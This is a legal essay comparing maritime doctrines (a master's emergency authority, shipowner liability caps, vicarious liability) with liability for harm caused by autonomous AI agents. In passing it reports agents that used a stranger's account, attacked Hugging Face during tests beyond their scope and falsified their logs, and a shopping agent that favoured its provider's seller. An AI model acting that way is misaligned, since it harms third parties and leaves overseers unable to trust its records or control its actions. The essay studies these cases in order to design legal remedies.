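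The other treaty is the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS). Regulation 34-1 of its chapter V forbids anyone, including the owner and the charterer, to stop the master from taking a decision that, in his professional judgment, is necessary for safety at sea or protection of the marine environment. Modern communication made such a rule more necessary, because an owner who can reach the master can also pressure him.

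A master's formal right to refuse doesn't always work in practice. In *The master's responsibility*, Chubb recalls standing on the bridge of a laden tanker during the Somali piracy crisis when someone rang the captain to ask for a different route. It would save two days but cross the most dangerous part of the Gulf of Aden without guards. The caller said the decision was the captain's, but Chubb understood that the captain would lose his job if he refused. The ship changed course. This is one man's recollection, but it shows why the right to refuse needs protection against dismissal.

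### An AI agent with a lorry full of butter

Suppose the bakery's AI agent is overseeing a refrigerated lorry that carries $20,000 of the bakery's butter. It may spend up to $500 without approval. At one in the morning the refrigeration fails, and the driver reports that the butter will spoil by five. A cold store an hour away offers a night's storage for $1,200. The messaging system through which the agent receives its instructions has just gone down. An agent that followed the rules for masters would proceed like this:

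1. Check that there is an emergency. The office opens at eight, three hours after the butter spoils, so waiting would cost the bakery most of the $20,000. If the lorry were carrying flour, the agent would have to wait.
2. Try to ask. The agent should call the purchasing manager's mobile, the deputy and any night number, and say what it proposes to spend and when it needs an answer. It can send the lorry towards the cold store at once and keep calling until the lorry arrives.
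3. Choose what the bakery would choose. Storage costs $1,200 and leaves the bakery free to decide in the morning. A factory offers $12,000 for the butter, but selling would lose $8,000 and nobody could undo it. The agent must also not favour a dearer cold store because its developer earns a commission there.
4. Do no more than the emergency requires. One night's storage is justified, but a three-month contract is not.
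5. Return to the $500 limit as soon as someone answers, and account for the money, the calls and the options it rejected.

The agent that charged the café would have failed several of these steps. It never tried to phone anyone, the bakery could probably have bought flour elsewhere in the morning, and no prudent buyer uses a stranger's account. OpenAI's agents had an even weaker case, because the company was available to consult and being unable to complete a test is not an emergency.

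If a human delegate met all the conditions, the cold store could clearly hold the bakery to the contract, even though $1,200 exceeds the delegate's limit. The law treats software differently. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential American summary of the case law, a computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense. But most American states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can make a contract for its user even if no human has reviewed the terms. A court might therefore hold the bakery to the storage contract without considering necessity, and perhaps to a foolish contract too. The conditions would then be most useful as limits that deployers write into an agent's instructions and into their own agreements with suppliers.

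### What carries over from ships, and what does not

The most useful idea to borrow is authority that widens only when the agent cannot ask the owner. The usual alternatives are to give the agent a high spending limit every night or to let the butter spoil. The duties to try to ask first and to account for its actions afterwards also suit software well, since an agent can call five people in a minute and record each attempt.

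Deployers could exploit the communication condition, however. If the bakery gives its agent no number to call at night, the agent can never ask at night, and its powers grow because the owner did not want to be woken. The Winson suggests a fair rule that a principal who stays silent must pay reasonable expenses. But the bakery should not be able to rely on its own silence against anyone else.

The law gives masters discretion partly because of what they stand to lose, and an AI agent has nothing comparable at stake. A state can withdraw a master's licence, a court can imprison him, and he may drown with his crew if he misjudges a storm.

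Good faith is also harder to check in an AI agent. A judge can ask what a fur dealer gained from a sale, but the evidence about an agent would be its training and its logs, and some of OpenAI's agents falsified their logs. An agent may also be mistaken about the emergency, or tricked. Someone who wanted cheap butter could send it a false report that the refrigeration had failed. It would help to place on buyers the burden that *The Julia Blake* placed on lenders. A factory that buys butter at 60% of its value from an unattended agent in the middle of the night should have to ring the bakery first, or risk having to return the butter.

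An AI agent should have only part of the independence that SOLAS gives a ship's master. It would be reasonable to let an agent refuse to continue a task it judges dangerous, but not to let it refuse an order to stop, because its judgment may be the problem. The engineer on call has a stronger claim to protection. An employee who halts a test at night because agents have reached the internet is in much the same position as the tanker captain, and needs to know that halting it won't end their career.

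The butter belongs to the bakery, and the cold store has agreed to take it. If the agent instead broke into the cold store's booking system and cancelled another customer's space, that customer's fish might rot. Necessity might explain the agent's action, but the customer would still need someone to pay for the fish. At sea, a claim like this is made against the shipowner under separate rules, which often cap the amount.

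## From the Amiable Nancy to the Dali: what the shipowner pays for the master's faults

When a ship's master sails carelessly and injures a stranger, the shipowner usually has to pay. The owner chose the master, earns money from the voyage and is easier to sue than a sailor. Maritime law lets the master act alone, for example by pledging cargo in an emergency, and in turn holds the owner liable for his mistakes. But American courts have been reluctant to punish owners for misconduct they did not order, and legislatures have let owners cap the compensation they owe.

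### Compensation without punishment

In 1814, while the United States was at war with Britain, the crew of the American ship *Scourge* boarded and plundered a neutral Haitian schooner, the *Amiable Nancy*. The *Scourge* was a privateer, a private ship with a government licence to capture enemy vessels. Its owners were far away and knew nothing of the robbery.

In *The Amiable Nancy* (1818), the US Supreme Court made those owners pay for the losses their crew had caused, but not for the profits the schooner might have earned on its voyage. Justice Story wrote that the robbers might deserve exemplary damages (now usually called punitive damages), which courts add to compensation as punishment. He thought the owners did not deserve them because they were "innocent of the demerit of this transaction".

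By 1989, shipowners could reach their ships by radio. That March, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* hit a reef in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Its master, Joseph Hazelwood, had been drinking before the voyage and had left the bridge shortly before a difficult turn. The jury heard disputed testimony that Exxon's managers knew he had started drinking again after treatment. It set punitive damages at $5,000 for Hazelwood and $5 billion for Exxon. An appeal court later reduced Exxon's damages to $2.5 billion.

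Exxon relied on *The Amiable Nancy* to argue that it should pay no punitive damages for its master's recklessness. In *Exxon Shipping v. Baker* (2008), the Supreme Court split four to four on this point because Justice Alito took no part. The tie left the appeals court's ruling against Exxon in place but set no national precedent. The justices then cut the punitive award to $507.5 million, the same amount as the compensation, and made that one-to-one ratio the ceiling for similar maritime cases. They left open the possibility of larger awards where the wrongdoer acted maliciously or for gain, or where the harm is small or hard to detect.

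The exception for hidden harm matters for AI agents. If a developer's agents cause $4 million of damage, but the victims of only $1 million of it find out who was responsible, compensation alone costs the developer $1million. It then has too little reason to prevent the other $3 million. Punitive damages can make up the difference, and they might be justified in a case like the Medicare breach, which the Australian government did not hear about for months. Under Story's rule, OpenAI would have to pay for the damage from the Hugging Face attack, but it could be punished only for what its own staff did, such as restarting the tests on 7 July.

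### A cap set by what is left of the ship

Congress passed the Limitation of Liability Act in 1851, a few years after the Supreme Court made the owners of the steamboat *Lexington* pay for a bank's coins that went down with it. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *Without Limits?*, the Act was meant to encourage shipbuilding and investment in shipping. Without the Act, a merchant who invested in a ship could lose the ship and everything else he owned because of a master he could not supervise.

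Claimants must first show that negligence caused the accident, or that the ship was unseaworthy, meaning unfit for the voyage. The owner must then prove that it had no "privity or knowledge", meaning that it was neither personally involved in the fault nor aware of it. If the owner succeeds, the claimants share a fund equal to the ship's value after the accident plus the pending freight for that voyage.

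The fund is smallest when the ship is a total loss. After the *Titanic* sank, its owners asked an American court to cap their liability at about $92,000, mainly the value of the surviving lifeboats and the freight. An 1886 Supreme Court decision also keeps insurance money for the lost ship out of the fund. Congress partly corrected this in the 1930s by adding a minimum for deaths and injuries on seagoing ships, now $420 per ton of the ship's size.

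Whether a company can cap its liability depends on what its officers, managing agents and supervising employees knew, including those ashore. Squire Patton Boggs draw this rule from *Hercules Carriers* (1985), which arose when a freighter knocked down part of the Sunshine Skyway Bridge in Florida. The owner normally keeps the cap if the master makes a navigational mistake, but can lose it if a manager fails to train the crew or repair the steering.

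### The London convention and the Solong

Britain and many other shipping nations limit shipowners' liability under a convention agreed in London in 1976 and amended in 1996. The limits, which governments have since raised, depend on the ship's tonnage, so they are the same whether the ship sinks or survives undamaged. Owners almost never lose the right to limit their liability. The drafters rejected an older test, "actual fault or privity", because under it an owner could lose that right through simple negligence. They reasoned that insurers could cover higher limits if courts rarely set them aside.

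The Admiralty Court in London applied this bargain to an extreme case on 22 May 2026. The small container ship *Solong* had hit the anchored tanker *Stena Immaculate* at full speed, though the tanker had been visible on radar for more than half an hour. A seaman died, and a jury convicted the *Solong*'s master, Vladimir Motin, of gross negligence manslaughter. The tanker's owners and operators argued that the *Solong*'s owners must have known about his dangerous habits. In *MS "Solong" Schiffahrtsgesellschaft mbH & Co KG & Anor v Samskip Multimodal* (2026), Mr Justice Baker rejected the argument as speculation and refused to let it go to trial. The Maritime Executive's *UK Permits Liabilities Limitation in Solong-Stena Immaculate 2025 Allision* puts the cap on the owners' liability at about $20 million, to be split among all the claimants.

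Counsel in that case could find only one English decision in which a claimant had broken the convention's limit at trial, and the owner in that decision had arranged for his own ship to be sunk. Mr Justice Baker accepted that an owner could also lose the protection of the limit by knowingly employing a dangerous master, but only if the owner acted recklessly and realised that a collision would probably follow.

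| | US Act of 1851 | London convention, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | Value of the ship after the accident plus pending freight, with a minimum for deaths and injuries | Fixed sums that rise with tonnage |
| Who must prove the owner's state of mind | The owner | The claimant |
| What removes the cap | The owner's involvement in or knowledge of the fault | Intent, or recklessness with knowledge that such a loss would probably result |

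### The Dali and the $43.7 million cap

The container ship *Dali* lost power twice in four minutes as it left Baltimore early on 26 March 2024. It struck the Francis Scott Key Bridge, which collapsed and killed six construction workers. Within days, the ship's owner, Grace Ocean, and its manager, Synergy Marine, asked a federal court to cap their liability at about $43.7 million.

Federal prosecutors put the economic loss at $5 billion or more, so the cap would have covered less than 1% of it. The ABA Journal reports that Maryland officials expect the new bridge alone to cost $4.3 billion to $5.2 billion. The London convention would not have helped much, because its limits for a ship of the *Dali*'s size, about 95,000 gross tons, come to roughly $175 million at the exchange rates of the time, and two-thirds of that is for deaths and injuries.

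The cap depended on what people ashore knew. Investigators traced the first blackout to a single loose wire, which an owner might honestly miss. The second blackout looks worse for the companies. In *Foreign Operators and Technical Superintendent of M/V Dali Indicted*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for Maryland alleges that the ship relied on a flushing pump to supply fuel to two of its four generators. The pump did not restart by itself after a blackout. Prosecutors say that with the proper pumps the ship would have regained power in time to pass safely under the bridge.

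Prosecutors have charged two Synergy companies and Radhakrishnan Karthik Nair, the technical superintendent who looked after the *Dali* from shore. Nair told investigators that he did not know the pump was being used. In June 2026 the ship's chief engineer admitted that he had known the arrangement was unsafe and had not reported it to the Coast Guard. He also admitted that Nair had told him to send the ship's charterer a "convincing" email about fuel consumption to avoid drawing attention to the pump (Schuler, 2026, *Dali Chief Engineer Admits Criminal Conduct in Baltimore Bridge Allision*). Nair and the companies deny wrongdoing. The trial is set for October 2027, and American officials believe Nair is in India.

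These allegations concern the manager, not the owner. The 1851 Act protects owners, and a manager can use it only by showing that it controlled the ship so fully that it was in effect the owner. In January 2026 Judge James Bredar let Synergy try to prove this at trial. The argument is risky for a manager, because the more completely it ran the ship, the harder it is to claim that its staff knew nothing about the fuel supply.

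No court has decided whether the cap applied. In October 2024 the companies agreed to pay the federal government $102 million, mostly for clearing the channel. In May 2026, three weeks before the trial over the cap was due, Maryland finalised a settlement of $2.25 billion, more than fifty times the cap, which suggests the companies doubted they could keep it. The Maryland Attorney General's Office explained in *Attorney General Brown Announces Final Settlement with Owners and Operators* (2026) that it had examined the companies' resources, including their insurance limits, and thought this was the most it could recover, so in practice the insurance seems to have limited the amount.

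The companies also settled all the death and injury claims. On 25 August Bredar dismissed most of the remaining claims. He relied on *Robins Dry Dock* (1927), a Supreme Court decision that generally bars claims for lost income unless the accident damaged the claimant's own property. Longshoremen who lost work and companies that could not use the port therefore recover nothing. Baltimore may still claim for a damaged water main, and four cargo claims survive, as Simpson (2026) reports in *Judge Throws Out Bulk of Economic Claims Over Baltimore Bridge Tragedy*.

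A similar rule could leave many victims of AI agents without compensation. Suppose an agent disables a payment company for a day and 5,000 shops each lose $2,000 in sales. The payment company could claim for its damaged systems, but the shops might be unable to recover their $10 million from anyone. In 2019 the California Supreme Court rejected this kind of claim from businesses that had lost customers because of a nearby gas leak.

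### Owners who would rather not know

Like the hacking laws, a liability cap that owners lose if they knew of the problem gives companies a reason not to monitor. After a disaster, an owner whose weekly reports showed masters falling asleep on watch may have to pay in full, while an owner that never asked for reports may keep its cap.

The objection has much less force against the American Act than against the London convention. Under the Act, the owner has to prove its ignorance, and courts treat the owner as knowing what a reasonable inquiry would have revealed. For deaths and injuries, Congress also made the owner answerable for what the master or superintendent knew when the voyage began. Under the convention, claimants need evidence of what senior managers actually knew, which is hard to get from a company that keeps no reports.

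An owner who stays ignorant still pays in full for every accident below the cap and may lose the ship as well. The perverse incentive applies only to disasters that exceed the cap, but those are the accidents society most wants owners to prevent.

After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, Congress adopted a better rule, under which an owner gains nothing by staying ignorant. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 makes the owner or operator of a leaking ship strictly liable up to a cap. It removes the cap if an employee or contractor caused the spill through gross negligence or by breaking a federal safety rule, regardless of what the managers knew. It also removes the cap if the owner or operator knew, or had reason to know, of the spill and failed to report it.

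### The Herald of Free Enterprise and the person ashore

International shipping rules took another approach and required owners to find out about problems on their ships. On 6 March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open, capsized within minutes and killed 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep. The master could not see the doors from the bridge and assumed they were shut. Other masters in the company had asked for a warning light on the bridge, but managers ashore had dismissed the idea. The official inquiry, under Mr Justice Sheen, found the company "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom. A manslaughter prosecution of the company collapsed in 1990 because prosecutors could not show that any one senior person was guilty.

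The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the International Safety Management Code in 1993. It became compulsory for passenger ships and tankers in 1998 and for most other large cargo ships in 2002. Under the code, a shipping company must run a documented safety system, with emergency procedures, reporting of accidents and faults, and regular audits. It must also name someone ashore with "direct access to the highest level of management" to monitor safety on each ship. A ship cannot trade internationally unless both it and the company hold valid certificates.

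Such a system would have given the request for a warning light a formal route to the directors, who could not easily have said later that they never heard of it. An owner who fails to set one up breaks the code even if no accident follows.

The system depends on people passing on what they know. In the *Solong* case, the tanker's side argued that the person ashore is automatically part of the company's "directing mind", so the owner knows whatever that person knows. Mr Justice Baker held that this was not arguable, because the person ashore is a link to the decision-makers, not one of them. The owner may therefore keep the cap on its liability if a report goes no further than the person ashore. The *Dali* also had safety certificates, but they did not reveal the flushing pump. If the chief engineer's account is right, the superintendent responsible for looking after the ship helped to hide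 the pump.

### A code for ships with nobody aboard

At its session of 13 to 22 May 2026, the IMO's safety committee adopted a code for ships that computers or people ashore can operate (IMO, *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew*, 2026). The code took effect on 1 July but is voluntary. The IMO expects to adopt a compulsory version by July 2030, to enter into force in January 2032.

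A ship with nobody aboard still has a human master, who keeps overall responsibility at all times, wherever he or she is. The code also requires a certificate for each remote operations centre, the place ashore where people run the ship. If regulators approved a centre's operators to control one ship, the regulators may need to review that approval for safety before the operators take on a second.

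Under IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, planning for a lost link starts before the voyage, when the operator defines an operational envelope. This describes the conditions in which the ship can operate safely, including its communications coverage. Losing one system need not matter if the ship can stay within the envelope. If it cannot, it should enter a fallback state that its designers chose and tested in advance. The code sensibly does not impose a single manoeuvre, since stopping dead would be dangerous in a busy channel. Whatever the ship does, it should avoid harming people, other ships, infrastructure and the sea.

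None of the code's chapters deals with compensation, so claims against these ships will fall under the existing rules on owners and caps.

### A cap, an insurer and a named person for AI agents

A liability cap based on the value of the agent, like the one based on the value of the ship, would be useless. A copy of an agent has no resale value, and its deployer can delete it after the accident, so the café would recover nothing. A limit fixed in advance is more workable. It could rise with the amount of damage the agents are able to do, judged by factors such as how much money they can spend, which systems they can enter and how many run at once. The bakery's single purchasing agent would have a low limit, and a test with tens of thousands of hacking agents would have a very high one.

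It is less obvious that AI companies should have a liability cap at all. Congress capped shipowners' liability in 1851 to attract investment in shipping, but large AI developers have no shortage of investors. Insurability is a better reason, since an insurer can price a known maximum more easily than an unlimited risk. That reason applies more to the bakery than to OpenAI, which can bear a much larger loss. Any cap should therefore give victims something in exchange.

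After the *Torrey Canyon* spilled oil off Cornwall in 1967, governments agreed a treaty that made tanker owners strictly liable up to a cap. A tanker carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil must have insurance or similar security, and victims can claim directly from the insurer. Under a similar rule, the bakery would need a policy before its agent could make payments. The café could claim its $9,000 from the insurer without proving carelessness, and would still collect if the bakery went bankrupt. If each payment carried the policy number, the café would know which insurer to contact. Banks and suppliers could refuse to deal with uninsured agents, as ports turn away uninsured tankers.

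One faulty update to a widely used model could make thousands of agents fail at once, a risk insurers rarely face at sea. An insurer with 10,000 such customers, each covered for $1 million, could owe $10 billion. Governments might have to require less insurance at first, or pay for the largest losses themselves.

A named person would address a different weakness. The OpenAI leaders who restarted the tests on 7 July had not grasped the warnings their own staff had seen. Someone with a duty to take such warnings to the leaders, and the authority to keep the tests closed until they answered them, might have prevented the restart. The law should also treat the company as knowing whatever this person knows, which the court in *Solong* refused to do for ships. Otherwise a developer could satisfy the rule by appointing someone who never passes anything on.

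The bakery could name its purchasing manager as the agent's contact instead of setting up a safety department, provided that the agent can reach the manager by phone at any hour and the manager can cancel the agent's access from home.

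## The drunken sailor, the leaked payroll and the airline chatbot: the employer's liability

A shipowner's duty to pay for the master's mistakes is an example of vicarious liability, which makes one person, usually an employer, pay for another's wrong. On land it applies to bus companies, hospitals and bakeries, normally without a cap. The employer pays even if it chose the worker well and supervised him closely. This makes the rule attractive for harm caused by an AI agent out of reach, because the café would not have to find out what the bakery's staff knew or whether they had been careless.

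### What the victim has to prove

In *Trustees of the Barry Congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses v BXB*, Lord Burrows (2023) restated the English rules for the UK Supreme Court. To hold an organisation liable, a victim has to show that the worker was its employee or something close to it, that the worker committed a tort (a civil wrong), and that the wrong was closely enough connected with the work. Judges assess the relationship by looking at who benefits from the work, how much the organisation controls it, and who can appoint and dismiss the worker. Wages and a contract are not required. An unpaid elder of the Jehovah's Witnesses was close enough to an employee, but the organisation was not liable for a rape he committed at his home, because the crime was too remote from his work as an elder.

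The rule does not cover independent contractors. In 2020 the same court held that Barclays Bank was not liable for sexual assaults that a self-employed doctor allegedly committed while examining its job applicants at his house.

In 2012 Lord Phillips listed five reasons for making employers pay for their workers' wrongs: the employer can usually pay and insure, the worker acts on its behalf, the work is part of its business, the employer created the risk by assigning the work, and it has some control over the worker. Lord Reed later gave little weight to the employer's ability to pay and insure or to its control over the worker. He thought the best reason was that an enterprise that benefits from someone's work should bear the cost of wrongs done in the course of it. On that reasoning, an employer can't escape liability by showing that nobody could have reached the worker in time.

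An employer also can't escape liability by forbidding the harmful act. In *Limpus v. London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a driver pulled his horse-drawn bus across the road to block a rival bus and overturned the rival. The company had given its drivers cards with instructions not to race or obstruct other buses. Most of the judges held it liable anyway, because the driver was doing his job, though in a forbidden way. Justice Willes reasoned that employers could otherwise avoid liability with secret instructions. He also wanted injured people to have a claim against someone who could pay, which a bus driver could not. If the bakery's agent were an employee, a written rule against using other people's passwords would not protect the bakery.

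An employer may not be liable for harm a worker causes on a detour for the worker's own purposes. In *Joel v. Morison* (1834), a cart knocked down a pedestrian in the City of London, and the cart's owner said his servant was not supposed to be there. Baron Parke told the jury that the owner was liable if the servant had made a detour while on the owner's business, but not if he was "on a frolic of his own", a phrase employers have quoted ever since. The jury found the owner liable and awarded the pedestrian £30.

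### The sailor who turned the wheels

Shortly after midnight on 14 March 1963, a seaman named Lane came back from shore leave, after drinking heavily, to the *Tamaroa*, a United States Coast Guard ship under repair in a floating dry dock in Brooklyn. On his way along the dock wall he turned three large wheels about twenty times each, opening valves that let water into the tanks on one side of the dock. He mumbled to two shipmates that he had turned some valves, but neither did anything. Within an hour parts of the dock had sunk and the ship had fallen against its wall. Nobody was hurt. *Ira S. Bushey & Sons, Inc. v. United States* (Weinstein, 1967) reports that the dock's owner claimed $750,000 from the government, and that the government claimed twice as much for its ship. The owner won its claim and defeated the government's.

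On appeal, the government relied on a rule that a worker must act at least partly to serve the employer. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons, Inc. v. United States*, Judge Friendly (1968) showed how far courts had stretched that rule to reach a fair result. An earlier court had decided that a drunken boatswain who punched a sleeping man while ordering him to get to work might have thought he was serving the ship, but nobody could suggest how Lane might have thought he was serving his employer.

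Friendly dropped the requirement. He held that a business cannot justly disclaim responsibility for accidents "characteristic of its activities". Sailors drink when they are ashore, and these sailors had to walk past the dock's equipment to reach their beds. It didn't matter that nobody could have predicted that one of them would turn the wheels. Friendly's test was broader than the one in negligence law, which concerns the dangers a careful person should guard against. He asked what harm an employer should expect from its activity over the long run, even if it takes every reasonable precaution.

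Under his rule, the government would not have had to pay if Lane had set fire to the bar where he was drinking, because a sailor in a bar is no more dangerous than anyone else there. It also would not have had to pay if Lane had recognised the dock's security guard as his wife's lover and shot him, because that quarrel would have come from his private life.

Friendly doubted that his ruling would prevent accidents. Lane had a clean record, so better screening would probably not have caught him. If the dock's owner had borne the loss, its insurer might have insisted on locks for the valves, which most modern dry docks already had. The first reason for doubt is much weaker for AI agents, because a developer can test an agent thousands of times before release and change every copy after an accident. The point about locks still applies, because the café could have changed a password that a former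 employee had taken with him. A court could account for this by reducing the café's damages instead of excusing the bakery.

### The auditor who leaked the payroll

Andrew Skelton, a senior IT auditor at the British supermarket chain Morrisons, had a grudge against the company over disciplinary proceedings. When Morrisons asked him to send its payroll data to its external auditors, KPMG, he did so, but in November 2013 he also copied the data onto a memory stick and took it home (*WM Morrison Supermarkets plc v Various Claimants*, UK Supreme Court, 2020). In January 2014 he put the details of 99,998 employees on the internet. He later sent them to newspapers, and he went to prison for eight years.

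Thousands of employees sued Morrisons. 5RB's *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc v Various Claimants* (2020), a case note from a barristers' chambers, puts the number at 9,263, while the court's summary puts it at over 5,500. The trial judge rejected the claim that Morrisons had itself broken the law on handling data, but held it vicariously liable for Skelton's actions. The Court of Appeal agreed.

The UK Supreme Court reversed the lower courts in April 2020. Lord Reed thought they had given too much weight to the unbroken chain of events from the day Skelton received the data to the day he published it. An employer is not liable merely because a job gave an employee the opportunity to do wrong, and Skelton was authorised only to collate the data and send it to KPMG. His motive, which was to hurt Morrisons, also mattered, because the law distinguishes an employee who is furthering the employer's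 business, however misguidedly, from one who is pursuing his own ends.

Each court might well have decided the other's case the opposite way. An American judge following Friendly could hold the employer liable for Skelton's leak, because any company with a large payroll risks a leak by an aggrieved employee, and Skelton's grudge came from his work and not from his home life. An English judge would struggle to describe Lane's valve-turning as a misguided way of doing his job as a sailor.

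A decent argument for the English result is that by making Morrisons pay, the courts would have helped Skelton do the damage he intended. But the result left his colleagues with a claim against a man in prison. They had no more control over Skelton than the café has over the bakery's agent, and much less than Morrisons did. The American rule is better for victims. It also has an advantage in cases involving AI agents, because it doesn't require a court to determine a piece of software's motive.

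### The airline's chatbot and other disputes about software

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt needed to fly to a grandmother's funeral. A chatbot on Air Canada's website said a passenger could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline then refused the discount because its policy did not allow claims after travel.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. He found that Air Canada had not taken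 reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages.

Air Canada's argument would have been odd even if the chatbot had been a person, because companies are ordinarily responsible for what their employees tell customers. But Rivers treated the chatbot's words as Air Canada's own careless statement instead of relying on vicarious liability. His decision does not bind other courts, though it is consistent with California's rule against blaming an AI system's autonomy.

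*Mobley v. Workday* looks more like an agency case, but the agent is a company, Workday. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used Workday's recruitment software, and got none of them. He sued Workday, not the employers. American discrimination statutes also cover an employer's agents, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that the employers had delegated candidate screening to Workday. She saw no reason to distinguish between human and software decision-makers, since doing so could gut the discrimination laws. In May 2025 she allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Workday had said in a court filing that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period at issue. The rulings let Mobley try to prove discrimination but do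 not decide whether it happened.

Vicarious liability would make the employers pay for Workday's wrong, whereas Lin's theory makes Workday liable for its own wrong, so a supplier cannot avoid liability by blaming the customer who uses its software. The theory could help the café if the bakery had closed down, but only where a statute covers agents in the same way.

German courts have also treated software's output as the company's own act. In February 2024 the regional court in Kiel held a business information service directly responsible after its software wrongly reported that a firm faced deletion from the commercial register for lack of assets. The service said the process was fully automated, but the judges found that it had chosen to publish whatever the software produced. In September 2025 the regional court in Hamburg ordered xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from repeating a false claim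 about a campaign group's funding. That month a Frankfurt court rejected a doctors' association's complaint about one of Google's AI summaries of search results because the summary, read as a whole, was not false. The court did not excuse Google on the ground that software had written it.

None of these disputes is truly about vicarious liability. A court can easily treat a chatbot's statement as the company's own, because the company publishes it under its own name. It would find it much harder to say that the bakery, which published nothing, had itself decided to enter a stranger's account when its agent did so.

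### If software commits no wrong, there is nothing to pass on

An employer is vicariously liable only if somebody else has committed a wrong. As Burrows explains, the employer pays because the worker broke a duty to the victim, even if the employer broke none itself. An AI agent is not a legal person and owes nobody a duty, so strictly the bakery's agent has committed no wrong for which the bakery could be liable. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce is a group of judges and lawyers that publishes non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology. It took the same view in its draft legal statement on AI harms, issued for consultation in January 2026, reasoning that nobody can be vicariously liable for AI because AI has no legal personality.

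The statement is probably right about the present law, but a company is still liable for its human staff. The people who restarted OpenAI's tests on 7 July worked for OpenAI. If a court found that they had been careless, OpenAI would have to pay damages under rules more than a century old.

The gap appears when no human was careless. Huberman (2021), in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, points out that the law then treats the machine's behaviour much like a natural event, and the victim bears the loss. If the bakery employed a night clerk who charged the café's account for the bakery's flour, the café could recover its $9,000 from the bakery without proving carelessness. If an AI agent replaced the clerk and did the same thing, the bakery would save the clerk's wages and might also escape liability. A rule that rewards companies for replacing people with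 software, whether or not the software is safer, is hard to defend.

Scholars have proposed several ways to treat an AI agent's act as a wrong. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, two Yale law professors, offer the simplest in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They would judge an AI program by an objective standard, such as what a reasonable person would have done, and hold the people who design, deploy or use it to that standard. Courts already judge humans this way. In a road accident case, a judge compares the driver's conduct with a careful driver's and need not determine what the driver was thinking. No reasonable buyer pays with a stranger's account, so the agent's act would count as a wrong.

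This works well for negligence but less well for laws that require intention. For those, Ayres and Balkin suggest presuming that an actor intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions. That presumption seems fair in a civil claim, but in a prosecution under a hacking statute it could send somebody to prison for an intention that no human had.

An objective standard also needs a benchmark. If courts compared the bakery's agent with other AI agents, any failing they all shared would become acceptable. A competent human in the same job is a better minimum, because an act that would be plainly wrong for a clerk harms the victim just as much when a machine does it.

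Huberman would go further and make the machine a legal agent but not a legal person. Its acts would have legal effect, but it would have no rights and could not be sued. Whoever deployed it would be liable for wrongful harm it caused in the course of its deployment. The slave who commanded a Roman merchant ship is a loose precedent for this arrangement.

In practice, his proposal and the objective standard lead to nearly the same rule: the deployer is liable whenever a human who did the same thing on the same job would have committed a tort. A legislature could write that rule in one sentence without deciding what kind of thing an AI agent is.

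### Duties for agents, and companies for agents to act through

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter, proposes giving legal duties to the AI systems themselves, which could bear them without having legal rights. Developers would have to design agents that refuse to break important laws even when users tell them to. If an agent breached a duty, a court could attribute that wrong to the company behind it.

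The main benefit of this proposal is preventing harm, since an agent that reliably refuses to use stolen passwords protects the café at two in the morning, when no human can. This depends on developers being able to build such an agent. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face described their own conduct as out of scope and unethical but carried on, so an agent can evidently recognise a rule and still break it.

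Nobody can attribute a wrong without knowing which agent committed it. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a householder who taps "Yes" when an app offers to speed up the home internet. The app's agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model, and sends out a group of cheaper agents to survey the neighbourhood. Three months later the FBI calls, because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. The cheap agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the change.

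They distinguish "thin" identity, which connects each action to a human who can answer for it, from "thick" identity, which sorts the agents into lasting units with stable goals so that a penalty falls on the one that misbehaved. To establish both, they propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. Each of its official acts would carry a digital certificate that a victim could trace to the company and its owners. The owners could be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. The AI managers would need the company's money and computing power for their own goals, so they would have a reason to avoid damages and to watch the agents below them.

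The certificate would help with contracts. If the bakery's agent had presented one to the supplier, the café could have learned within a day whose agent had used its account. The certificate would help much less with a break-in, because an agent using a stolen password has no reason to present its certificate, and under the proposal an act without one is not legally the A-corp's act. The rule would need to make the company liable for whatever its agents do, certified or not. As with Delaware's proposed AI companies, the law would also have to make the owners put in enough money.

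The theory of incentives is also weaker for AI agents, because an agent that will stop running when its task ends loses nothing if its company later goes bankrupt. Kolt warns that the usual ways of keeping human agents honest, including incentives and enforcement, might fail with AI agents, although he finds agency law useful for identifying what can go wrong.

### Two warnings about the comparison with employees

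Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, stress that a software agent, unlike a human one, faces no financial or criminal penalties. If you authorise a human agent to spend up to $100 on a delivery and he spends $150, he may owe you the other $50, but a program cannot owe you anything. This weakens the analogy with employment, because vicarious liability normally lets the victim sue the employer as well as the worker, who remains liable. With an AI agent, only the employer is liable, unless the victim or the employer has a claim against the developer.

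They also raise the problem of loyalty. In their example, a shopping agent finds an item at $425 and at $450 and buys the more expensive one because the agent's provider has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would break a duty to the customer. The customer may never learn about the cheaper offer.

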